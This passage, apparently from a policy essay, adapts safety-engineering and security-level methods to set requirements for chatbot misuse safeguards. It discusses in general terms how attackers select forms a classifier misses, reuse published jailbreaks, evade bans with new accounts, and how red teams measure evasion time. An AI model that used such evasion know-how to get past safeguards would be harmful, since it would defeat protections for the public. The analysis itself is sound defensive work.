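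Real tries are not independent, so the true chance of success can be lower or higher than 63%. A classifier that gives the same answer to the same text will block a repeated request every time, so sending it 1,000 times amounts to one try. But people also learn from refusals, so their later tries can be better than their first. The 63% is only a rough guide, but it shows why limiting tries is valuable. Suppose a monitor bans each account after 20 blocked requests. The chance of success per account falls to 2%, and anyone who wants 1,000 tries needs 50 accounts. If people could not come back after a ban, a classifier without bans would need a miss rate about 50 times lower to protect equally well.

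### Selection

The earlier formula for PFD weights each form of a demand by how common it is. The tester chooses those weights in a test, but attackers choose them in use, and they prefer the forms that the safeguard misses.

Suppose a harmful request can take 100 forms and the classifier always misses two of them. A test that uses each form once gives a PFD of 2%. Someone who works through the forms in random order will find one of the two after an average of about 34 tries, and from then on the PFD for that person is 100%. The 2% figure is correct for someone who knows nothing about the classifier and tries once.

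The biology questions of Brown and colleagues show the same effect in real models. They tried six kinds of attack on GPT-5, with success rates from 1.3% to 50.6% and an average of about 24%. An attacker who knows which kind works best has no reason to use the others, so the average understates that attacker's success rate. Choosing the best attack also narrows the differences between models. Asked outright, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 15% of the questions correctly, more than eleven times as many as GPT-5. Under the best attack on each model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 67.3% correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.6%, a difference of only about a third. A customer who compared the two models on plain requests would have greatly overestimated how much safer GPT-5 was against a determined user. Even the best of the six attacks gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone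 may find a better one, which is also why red-team results depend so much on the effort behind them.

### Reuse

A jailbreak that works for one person can work for everyone who hears about it. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on cybersecurity in safety standards, ranks a weakness by how far anyone has got towards exploiting it. At the lowest level nobody knows the weakness exists, at the second someone knows but has no way to exploit it, and at the third a working exploit exists. Weaknesses inside a protected system have two further levels, because the attacker still has to find a way in and install the exploit. If ordinary input can trigger the weakness, the third level is the last. A public chatbot accepts input from anyone, so its jailbreaks are of this kind. The chapter adds that an exploit can be sold or given away however hard it was to develop, so any number of people can use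 an exploit that only an expert could have developed.

Copying makes the yearly number of successes far less predictable. Suppose 1,000 people a year each try once against a safeguard with a PFD of 0.1%. If they act separately, about one a year succeeds, and more than five should succeed in fewer than one year in a thousand. If instead the first to succeed publishes the method, and 300 others copy it before the developer blocks it, about 63% of years have roughly 300 successes and the rest have none, an average of about 190 a year. A test with 1,000 different requests would give a PFD of 0.1% in both cases.

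*The Notion of Security Risk* concludes that engineers shouldn't speak of the probability of an attack. Whether someone uses an exploit depends on motives and opportunities, which can change while the system stays the same. In its example, a protective device in a building malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis accepts that. An intruder who can reprogram the device could make it malfunction every day. This objection is hard to answer for a single building, because nobody can say how likely a particular person is to take an interest in it. Attack rates are easier to estimate for a chatbot with millions of users, just as insurers can estimate burglary rates without predicting what any individual burglar will do. The estimated attack rate would still need revising whenever a new jailbreak spread.

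### Response

The effects so far change how often the safeguard fails, but the safeguard also changes how often people try to get past it. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed, and the company then improves its classifier. These figures and those below are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
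| New classifier, same number of attempts | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| New classifier, most attackers give up | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| New classifier, those who remain are more skilled | 300 | 4% | 12 |

Ordinary LOPA predicts ten successes because it holds the number of attempts at 1,000. If attackers give up at random, there will be fewer than ten. It seems more likely that the first to give up are those whose attempts were failing. If 700 failed attempts drop out and the ten successes remain, the success rate among the other 300 is about 3.3%. If the remaining attackers also get better at defeating the new classifier, and the rate reaches 4%, there will be 12 successes, more than LOPA predicted despite 70% fewer attempts.

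The harm also depends on who the twelve are. If each of them is ten times as likely to carry out an attack as the average person among the original hundred, the improvement hasn't reduced the harm.

The response also makes the required PFD circular. LOPA divides the tolerable frequency by the demand rate, but here the demand rate is itself a function of the PFD, which can be written D(PFD):

successes per year = D(PFD) × PFD

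Suppose the company tolerates five successes a year and counts 300 attempts with the new classifier in place. Dividing 5 by 300 gives a required PFD of about 1.7%. If the company then relaxed the classifier to that level, some of the people who had given up would try again, and there would be more than five successes. For a risk graph, engineers estimate the demand rate as if the safeguard weren't there. That doesn't quite work for a chatbot, because one without any safeguards would attract people who would never bother with a guarded one, making the requirement too strict. The company needs to know how many people would try at its target PFD, which it can't observe while the classifier is running at a different one.

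### Displacement to other models

Some of the 700 attackers who gave up may have gone to a different chatbot. If 500 did, and 10% of them succeeded there, the other company would have 50 extra successes. The first company would count 3 or 12 successes, depending on the skill of the attackers who stayed, but the total across both products would be 53 or 62. Functional safety has little need for a term that measures this displacement, because a working relief valve doesn't push the pressure into a neighbour's vessel.

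OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what appears to be a real case in which ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also described large-scale use of AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the operators ran on their own equipment. The refusal would count in the safeguard's statistics as a demand that it met, even though it doesn't seem to have prevented the campaign.

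However, attackers don't always move to the least restricted model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write propaganda about American technology policy. The groups could have run Chinese models themselves, and OpenAI could not tell why they hadn't.

How much displacement matters depends on the task. Many models can write a short political comment, so a refusal barely hinders a propagandist. On the biology questions of Brown and colleagues, the weak unrestricted model did little better than guessing, which suggests that people who had to rely on it would lose real capability. The relevant quantity is uplift, the increase in expected harm from making a system available, and it shrinks as the alternatives improve.

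### Cox's case against multiplying

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, has argued against this kind of multiplication in the field of counterterrorism. Several American methods for deciding which infrastructure to protect used the formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). For an AI safeguard, these correspond roughly to the demand rate, the PFD and the harm per miss. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between its three factors, that the risks it gives for different targets cannot simply be added, and that its scores don't show how best to divide a budget.

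An example with invented figures illustrates the objection about correlation. Suppose 900 amateurs and 100 experts each make one attempt. Each amateur has a 1% chance of success and does one unit of harm if they succeed, while each expert has a 50% chance and does 100 units. On average, the amateurs cause 9 units of harm in total and the experts 5,000. Across all 1,000 attempts, the average success rate is 5.9% and the average harm an attacker could do is 10.9 units, so the formula gives 1,000 × 0.059 × 10.9, or about 643 units. That is about an eighth of the true total, because the attackers most likely to succeed are also the most dangerous. Averaging the harm over only the 59 successful attempts gives about 85 units each and the correct total.

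Repairs like these don't help when attackers change their plans. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows this with hypothetical records of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

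Each group succeeds about twice as often with B as with A. The defender sees only the bottom row and concludes that A is the bigger problem, but A looks worse there only because the elite have mostly used it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone moves to B at these rates, successes rise from 615 to about 1,029. An AI company that sorts its classifier's misses by type of request has records like the bottom row. A type with few misses may be well protected, or the skilled attackers may not have needed it yet.

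Attackers can also gather information before choosing an attack. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks, each of which could kill a million people. A has a 30% chance of working and B has a 60% chance. A defender using a conventional analysis would predict B and spend the whole defence budget on stopping it, which would save 900,000 of those lives if B succeeded. But if the attacker can first find out whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but they led to the worse decision because the attacker would act on better information.

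The estimates may also change what attackers do. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who avoids the targets that the defender's experts rank as most likely, so the top of the ranking is wrong because the experts produced it. Another attacker picks whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, which makes any ranking come true. If a company published a PFD for each kind of harmful request, it would show attackers which requests to try first.

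Cox's main opponents were Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They accepted that terrorists adapt and discussed game theory as a supplement, but held that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of risk, and that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or an earthquake, is conditional on what the analyst knows. In a later exchange, Ezell added that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that a small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

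Brown and Cox correctly argue that the formula can mislead, but their examples don't show how often it does so in practice. Unlike terrorism, much AI misuse is frequent. A company that sees thousands of scam attempts a month can notice a shift in tactics and revise its figures within weeks. Companies don't have that many cases involving mass-casualty weapons to learn from, so the criticism applies in full to those risks.

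### Replies from game theory and adversarial risk analysis

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) describes two options for analysts: treating an attacker's choice as one more uncertainty, or modelling it as a decision. Cox recommends modelling the decision in two steps. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage. This form of game theory accounts directly for attackers' responses because it derives the attacker's choice from the defender's.

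*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists several objections to game theory. Classical game theory assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and knows that its own are known, which is implausible when attackers hide what they know. It also assumes that attackers can calculate without limit. Because it expects them to do the most damaging thing possible, it tends to recommend expensive protection, although many opponents are less ruthless and less calculating. A game may also have several solutions, with no clear way to choose between them.

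Adversarial risk analysis, which researchers proposed in 2009, takes the side of the defender alone. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), they wanted to overcome the shortcomings of both game theory and conventional risk analysis, and others have since applied the method to piracy and cybersecurity, among other things. The defender chooses the defence d with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of d = Σ π(a) × loss(d, a)

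Here π(a) is the probability that the attacker takes action a, and loss(d, a) is the average loss from that action against defence d. Banks and colleagues regard π(a) as the hardest quantity to obtain. The defender estimates it indirectly, by assigning probabilities to what the attacker wants, can do and believes. A computer draws many simulated attackers from those distributions and finds the best action for each one. The share that choose a is the estimate of π(a). The defender can also allow for attackers who don't calculate at all. Banks and colleagues treat uncertainty about how the attacker reasons as a separate kind.

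An AI company could use the method to estimate how many people would try to get past a classifier. Each simulated attacker would have a certain amount of time, a value placed on success and a belief about the PFD, and would try only if the expected gain was worth the time. The company could run the simulation with a PFD of 10% and again with 1% to estimate how much the number of attempts would fall, instead of assuming a fall from 1,000 to 300 as in the earlier example.

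The weakness of this method is that the defender still has to make up the distributions. Analysts who don't know what real attackers know can't be sure that the imaginary ones they draw are realistic. Brown and Cox don't object to modelling attackers this way, and suggest using decision trees and game trees. Where the probabilities remain unknown, they would consider every set of probabilities that fits the evidence and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. To set a required PFD, an analyst would then assume the highest plausible number of attempts and the highest plausible attacker skill. This approach is cautious, and it can become very expensive if the analyst treats very high values as plausible.

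### What is known about real demand

The largest published numbers are for account bans. Anthropic (2025) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and, according to the January 2026 edition, 1.45 million in the second half. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

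Malicious use did not necessarily rise eightfold. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. Better detection or stricter enforcement raises the number of bans even if users' behavior doesn't change, and one person who keeps returning adds a ban each time. Some of the bans were also mistaken. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000 of those appeals, but most banned users never appealed, so the error rate for unappealed bans is unknown.

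Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a much smaller number. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to classify their methods, so they are neither a complete count nor a random sample. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* adds that the company recorded 13,873 actions on them, or about 17 per account. A demand rate based on recorded actions would therefore be about 17 times as high as one based on accounts.

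Anthropic banned 12.85 million accounts in the year to June 2026, about 15,000 times as many as the cyber study covers. Using one number instead of the other in LOPA would change the required PFD by the same factor. Neither number measures how often people ask for help with a particular kind of weapon.

OpenAI mostly publishes case studies. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported over 40 networks. A network can be a handful of accounts or a large organisation, so the count is a poor measure of the number of attempts. Estimates of the harm are also uncertain. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI judged that one romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and could not verify their claims.

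The harm per account also varies greatly. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes two people, apparently undergraduates, who ran groups of AI agents against roughly fifty organisations and obtained citizen records from a government agency. Each of them adds no more to the total than a person banned for using Claude in a country where it isn't supported.

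Anthropic's Transparency Hub doesn't include flag rates, the share of requests that a classifier marks as harmful. For rare harms, a flag rate mostly reflects false alarms anyway. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones. If harmful requests doubled, the total number of flags would rise by only about 1%.

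The more serious gap is that bans and flags don't record the misuse a company missed, which the PFD depends on. Outside information can reveal some of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, which OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. If companies recorded how many such leads concerned accounts they had already caught, they could roughly estimate their miss rate. For example, if they had already caught 15 out of 20, the estimate would be 25%. The estimate would cover only misuse that outsiders notice. They could plausibly notice scams that reach thousands of phones, but are much less likely to notice someone quietly asking about pathogens.

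## Levels defined by the attacker's capability

A company can't calculate a required PFD without knowing roughly how often people will attack and how they will respond to its safeguards. Engineers who protect factories and power stations from hackers have the same difficulty. Their main series of standards, IEC 62443, avoids it by basing the required level on the kind of attacker a system must withstand, regardless of how often that attacker appears. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a help page for users of industrial controllers, explains that engineers can calculate a SIL from measurable failures, while a security level (SL) is a qualitative degree of security.

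### The four security levels

Jens Braband, who works on railway systems at Siemens, explains the scheme in two papers. The definitions below are from Braband (2016), *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*.

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | simple | few | generic | low |
| SL 3 | sophisticated | moderate | specific to industrial control systems | moderate |
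| SL 4 | sophisticated | extended | specific to industrial control systems | high |

SL 1 covers mistakes and foreseeable misuse, so Braband thinks every safety system should meet it anyway. The other levels are defined without figures, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether five people with $50,000 have few resources or moderate ones.

A system gets a separate level for each of seven requirements: identifying users, controlling what they may do, protecting the system's integrity, keeping data confidential, restricting data flows, responding to events in time, and keeping the system available. Engineers write the levels as a vector in that order. Under (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2), for example, the system must identify users well enough to withstand the strongest attackers, but needs only SL 1 for confidentiality. *Security Assurance Levels* (Gilsinn and Schierholz, 2010) proposed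 a vector because security failures have more varied causes and consequences than safety failures, which makes a single number much harder to justify. However, vectors are more complex than a single number. Four levels and seven requirements give 16,384 possible vectors, and many pairs can't be ranked because each vector is stricter than the other on at least one requirement.

In a chatbot, refusal training and classifiers would mostly come under use control, and monitors and account bans under timely response. A developer might require SL 3 for both and SL 1 for availability, since an outage doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The fit is imperfect because a jailbreak is entered through the chat window by a customer who is authorized to use it.

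Once engineers have a vector, they look up the measures it calls for in part 3-3 of the standard. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) reports that SL 1 alone has 41 requirements, and that more than half of them duplicate what railway safety standards already demand. The standard can do without a failure probability because engineers install the measures in this catalogue and trust that they will stop the attacker in the definition. A chatbot developer can't use the catalogue, which covers industrial control systems, and would need other grounds for believing that a particular set of safeguards stops a particular attacker.

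The standard also uses levels in three ways. The target level is what the risk analysis requires. The capability level is the best that a product can reach if its owner configures it properly. The achieved level is what the installed system reaches. Suppose a developer has a target of SL 3 for use control and buys a classifier capable of SL 3, but loosens its threshold to reduce false refusals. If people with generic skills get through, the achieved level is only SL 1. The developer would have to tighten the threshold or compensate with another measure, such as human review of suspicious accounts.

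### The draft formula

The definitions describe attackers but don't tell a company which of them it should prepare for. In August 2015, a draft of part 3-2 of IEC 62443 offered a way to calculate the target level. The assessor rates the likelihood of a threat from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and multiplies the two ratings. The draft treats a score of 4 as tolerable, so the assessor divides by 4, subtracts ¼, rounds down, and caps the result at 4:

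target level = min(4, ⌊likelihood × impact ÷ 4 − ¼⌋)

| Likelihood | Impact | Score | Before rounding | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlikely (2) | minor (2) | 4 | 0.75 | SL 0 |
| remote (1) | critical (5) | 5 | 1 | SL 1 |
| unlikely (2) | major (4) | 8 | 1.75 | SL 1 |
| possible (3) | moderate (3) | 9 | 2 | SL 2 |
| likely (4) | major (4) | 16 | 3.75 | SL 3 |

Only scores of 20 and 25 lead to SL 4. SL 0 means no protection, which Braband considers senseless for a safety system.

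Braband's first objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. They don't show whether a moderate impact is twice or five times as bad as a minor one. The ratings could just as well be letters, and multiplying B by C has no meaning. The choice of numbers also affects the result. In the table, the unlikely major threat scores 8 and ranks below the possible moderate one, which scores 9. If the scale numbered a major impact 5 and a critical one 6, the categories would stay in the same order, but the major threat would score 10, rank above the moderate one and need SL 2.

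The draft also gives no reason for its tolerable score of 4. If that score were 6, the likely major threat would drop from SL 3 to SL 2.

Braband's other main objection is that the formula calculates a risk reduction, while the rest of the standard defines a level by a type of attacker, and nothing in the draft connects the two. This seems the most serious objection, because better ratings and a well-argued tolerable score wouldn't remove it. In the second row of the table, for example, a remote threat with critical impact gets SL 1, so the system needs protection only against accidents, even if the threat is a deliberate attack by experts. The formula also produces one number, but the standard requires seven. A company that copied the number into all seven places would often face very demanding requirements for things like confidentiality that hardly matter to safety.

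The draft presented the matrix and the formula only as examples. But Braband argues that they at least serve as a blueprint in the surrounding process, and calls the approach dangerous because it lets users skip qualitative thinking about security.

### Braband's alternative

Braband keeps the risk matrix but doesn't calculate with it. The assessor starts from SL 1 for every requirement, places each threat scenario in the matrix, and checks whether its cell is acceptable. If a scenario is unacceptable because of weak authentication and poor control of user rights, the assessor raises those two requirements to 2, which gives (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If another scenario involves tampering, the assessor raises integrity to 2 and, if that isn't enough, to 3. After each change the assessor rechecks all the scenarios, because a measure against one may affect the others.

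This at least makes people consider which weakness a higher level is supposed to fix. But they still have to judge how likely each scenario is before and after the change, and Braband argues in the 2017 paper that probabilities don't really apply to IT security. Targeted attacks aren't random, and one newly discovered vulnerability can overturn an assessment at once.

The same paper describes a German railway scheme from 2015 that starts from the attacker. Assessors score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and look up a provisional level:

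| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| System-specific know-how | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended know-how | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

Extended resources always lead to SL 4, on the grounds that a rich attacker can buy skills. Assessors then subtract a single level if one or more of these conditions apply: the attacker would have to come to the site, investigators could trace the attack, or the possible damage is limited. They don't score motivation separately, since it depends on where the attack takes place and whether anyone can trace it. A more recent European railway document, the *Security Guideline* (2023) by EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA, also contains a table of attacker knowledge and resources.

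Assessors using the scheme are supposed to rate a realistic attacker rather than one capable enough to succeed. Critics can object that the scheme focuses on capability and neglects particular attack scenarios. To address this, Braband proposes setting the level by attacker type and then checking it against the scenarios in a risk matrix. If a scenario still looks unacceptable, either the assessor misjudged the attacker or the scenario concerns something other than safety, such as damage to the company's reputation after a data breach.

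### What the published standard adopted

The 2015 draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. The version that passed, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), begins its introduction with "There is no simple recipe". It still includes a step for determining the target level, right after the assessor rates the risk without countermeasures. Its risk matrices are only examples in an informative annex. ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a paper from an industry alliance, says the standard defines what to do but not how to do it. A company therefore has to set a target level but can choose its own method.

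Some practitioners still want levels that express risk reduction, the reverse of what Braband wanted. Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World* reports that a group of experts drew up four possible new definitions, two of them based on risk. Most of the experts agreed that the existing definitions needed revision, and the group seemed to have a clear preference for risk reduction, but an IEC representative was reluctant to support such a large change. The argument for risk-based levels is that companies design their systems from a risk analysis, and levels based on attackers can give one industry too much protection and another too little.

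The article proposes measuring a defence by its probability of failure if attacked, which engineers would estimate by testing the defence against a library of known attacks. It contrasts this figure with the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which it wrongly calls unconditional. A PFD is conditional on a demand, and an attack is one kind of demand, so the proposed figure has the same selection problem as any other PFD.

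### Setting the level by consequence alone

Another option is to stop estimating likelihood. ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, a blog post, reports that security experts disagree about this. Some would set likelihood at one, because nobody can determine it accurately, and rank threats only by the severity of their consequences. Others make cautious estimates from the skill and access that an attack requires. The post attributes the disagreement to poor records of past incidents. It also notes that a control engineer may be working with a tolerable frequency of about once in 10,000 years, while IT staff deal with hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions a year.

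With the likelihood fixed at 5, the draft formula would turn the five impact ratings into SL 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. A developer could do this in an afternoon without inventing any attack rates. Fixing the likelihood at 5 is also fairly realistic for a public chatbot, because among millions of users somebody will eventually ask for almost anything.

Safeguards don't change the consequences of a successful attack. A nerve agent is just as deadly however many safeguards the attacker had to get past. If the developer assumes that an attack will succeed, better safeguards can't improve a system's rating, and the developer can never show that it has done enough. The developer can avoid this problem by assuming only that someone will attempt an attack, but must then estimate the chance of success, which depends on who the attacker is.

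The severity of an attack's consequences is a poor guide to who is likely to attempt it. If consequence set the level, a possible mass killing would get SL 4, and the safeguards would have to withstand attackers with extended resources, such as a state weapons programme. A programme with its own laboratories may gain little from a chatbot, while a lone amateur might gain a lot. The strictest level could therefore cause many false refusals in order to stop the attackers the chatbot helps least. ISAGCA's 2021 paper assumes a likelihood of one only for initial screening and requires an estimated frequency or probability in the detailed assessment, which seems a sensible limit on the use of consequence alone.

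### Rating the effort behind an attack

A security level describes an attacker who may be hypothetical, while two other schemes rate attacks that testers have found or imagined. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, uses a score called attack potential. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) gives the scoring for devices such as payment terminals. Evaluators score an attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and on the window of opportunity it needs, with more points for harder attacks. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), the European Union's version, uses the same factors.

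Evaluators score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another device using written instructions. The table shows scores for two invented jailbreaks, based on the published points for time, expertise and knowledge and leaving out the other factors.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | expert, three weeks: 5 points | proficient person, one day: 2 points |
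| Repeating it | layman, under an hour: 0 points | proficient person, one day: 3 points |
| Total | 5 points | 5 points |

The totals are equal, but once somebody publishes both methods, anyone can use A within an hour, while B still takes a skilled person a day. For a public chatbot, the points for repeating an attack are therefore more informative than the total. The general Common Criteria rules stopped separating the two phases with version 3.1. The Joint Interpretation Library kept them separate for these devices because users of the certificates need to know how hard an attack is to repeat once a script is public. If the certification body decides that an attack is no longer new, evaluators must stop counting the time and expertise that went into developing it, so jailbreak A would score zero.

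Under the guide, evaluators divide the time a computer runs unattended by three, because a computer can work 24 hours a day and a person about eight. A search for jailbreaks that ran unattended for 90 hours would count as 30 hours of effort.

Car makers rate attack feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive cybersecurity standard. It uses nearly the same factors as the Common Criteria, but the scale is reversed, so a high rating means an easy attack. A worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates two attack steps "high". One takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited opportunity, and another takes a proficient person one day with restricted information. The analyst then combines feasibility with impact, whereas the Common Criteria score covers only the attacker's effort. A highly feasible attack with a major effect on safety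 gets a risk value of 4 out of 5.

Most jailbreaks would probably be rated highly feasible by the standard of that example. A chatbot user needs only a computer and can usually keep trying, so two weeks of expert work wouldn't be enough to lower the rating. That rating may be right, but it wouldn't help a developer tell a safeguard that lasts two weeks from one that lasts a day, so the requirement needs to specify how many hours a safeguard must last.

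### A requirement for an AI safeguard

A requirement for the safeguards on a public chatbot could look like this, with invented figures:

> The safeguards must prevent the following kind of attacker from obtaining working instructions for a biological weapon. The attacker has a year's experience of defeating AI safeguards but knows only what is public about these ones. They spend up to 160 hours over three months and up to $5,000, and they have ordinary paid access, including up to 20 new accounts after bans.

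In the German railway scheme, this person would have low resources and system-specific know-how, which gives SL 3. The requirement would stay at SL 3 if the attacker worked anonymously from home. It would fall to SL 2 if the developer checked identity documents before opening an account, because the attack would then be traceable. That reduction is questionable here, because the risk of being traced probably deters a fraudster more than someone planning a mass killing.

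The written requirement is more useful than the label "SL 3" because a red team can tell when it has used up its 160 hours. It also shows that the developer has chosen not to cover someone who succeeds in the 161st hour, or anyone who then copies the method in a few minutes. The developer could add a second limit for people who start from published instructions. Neither limit accounts for how many people will try, so the requirement isn't enough to calculate a yearly frequency of harm.

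Developers' own frameworks describe attackers less precisely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets one threshold at a model that could help novices with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. This describes the attacker's skill in biology or chemistry, which the sample requirement leaves out. It doesn't describe their skill at defeating safeguards, and a novice in biology may be experienced at jailbreaking.

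The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closer. Its standard for more dangerous models calls for safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and for red teams to show this with realistic access and resources. The policy is more specific about model theft. It lists criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies among the attackers to be stopped, and excludes the most sophisticated state attackers. For misuse by customers, neither framework gives a limit in hours or money, so an outsider who learned that an expert had needed 160 hours to find a jailbreak couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met the standard.

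## From the attacker's effort to expected harm

A red team may find that an expert needs 160 hours to get past a chatbot's safeguards, but the developer can't tell from this alone how much harm to expect. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that harm. Its contributors include researchers from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

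Their uplift model measures a safeguard by how much time attackers need to evade it, rather than by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The required level is the amount of time evasion must take. This delay reduces harm only because attackers eventually give up, so the developer has to estimate how long they persist.

### What the developer has to estimate

Clymer and colleagues apply the calculation to one route to large-scale harm at a time, such as making a particular virus. They consider only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts once a novice has spent more than two weeks on it. Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year (a) and the average harm from a successful one (D), in deaths or money.

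The experts also estimate how much time people will invest. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for lone attackers who want to start an epidemic. Of those who put in at least a month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Righetti based these figures on past terrorist plots and a survey, and checked them against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. The estimate is rough, with a range of 2% to 30% for a full year.

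Two curves then give the chance of success after t weeks of work: p_none(t) for people without the chatbot, and p_unguarded(t) for people who have a version with no safeguards. Tests of what the chatbot can do help the experts estimate p_unguarded(t). Estimates of p_none(t) are uncertain too. In the survey that Righetti used, the median respondent gave someone with a science degree a 0.8% chance of synthesising a known virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Other answers differed by several orders of magnitude. These figures cover only the laboratory work, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid arrest.

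The last input comes from the red team. Its members get a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and they may reword the requests and attempt them in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded chatbot's answer), and plots the number of requests each member has gotten the chatbot to fulfill against the time they spent on evasion. Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. E(r) is a probability distribution because some attackers are faster than others.

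### The equations

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the harm per success, times the average chance of success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the distribution of the time that people invest, so the integral averages the chance of success over short and long attempts. The uplift is the risk with the guarded chatbot minus the risk without any chatbot:

uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_guarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

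Clymer and colleagues use the curve p_unguarded in their printed formula for the risk without a chatbot. This must be a slip, since they define p_none for that situation. With p_unguarded, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would give the chatbot a negative uplift, meaning that its release would appear to reduce risk.

The developer gets the guarded curve by shifting the unguarded one:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

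Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per week with the unguarded chatbot. A novice who makes ten a week makes 40 in four weeks. If getting those 40 requests past the safeguards takes another four weeks, the novice needs eight weeks to reach the chance of success they would have had after four without safeguards.

### A worked case

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year. Half of the attackers stop after 4 weeks, 40% after 12 weeks, and 10% after 40 weeks. The chance of success rises linearly from zero to the first figure in each column below, then from each figure to the next. All the figures are invented.

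| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without the chatbot | Success with the unguarded chatbot | Success if safeguards double the time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.75% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 2% | 10% | 5.7% |

With the unguarded chatbot, the average chance of success is 0.5 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 3.1%. Twenty attempts a year then give 0.62 successes. Without the chatbot, the average is 0.45%, which gives 0.09 successes a year.

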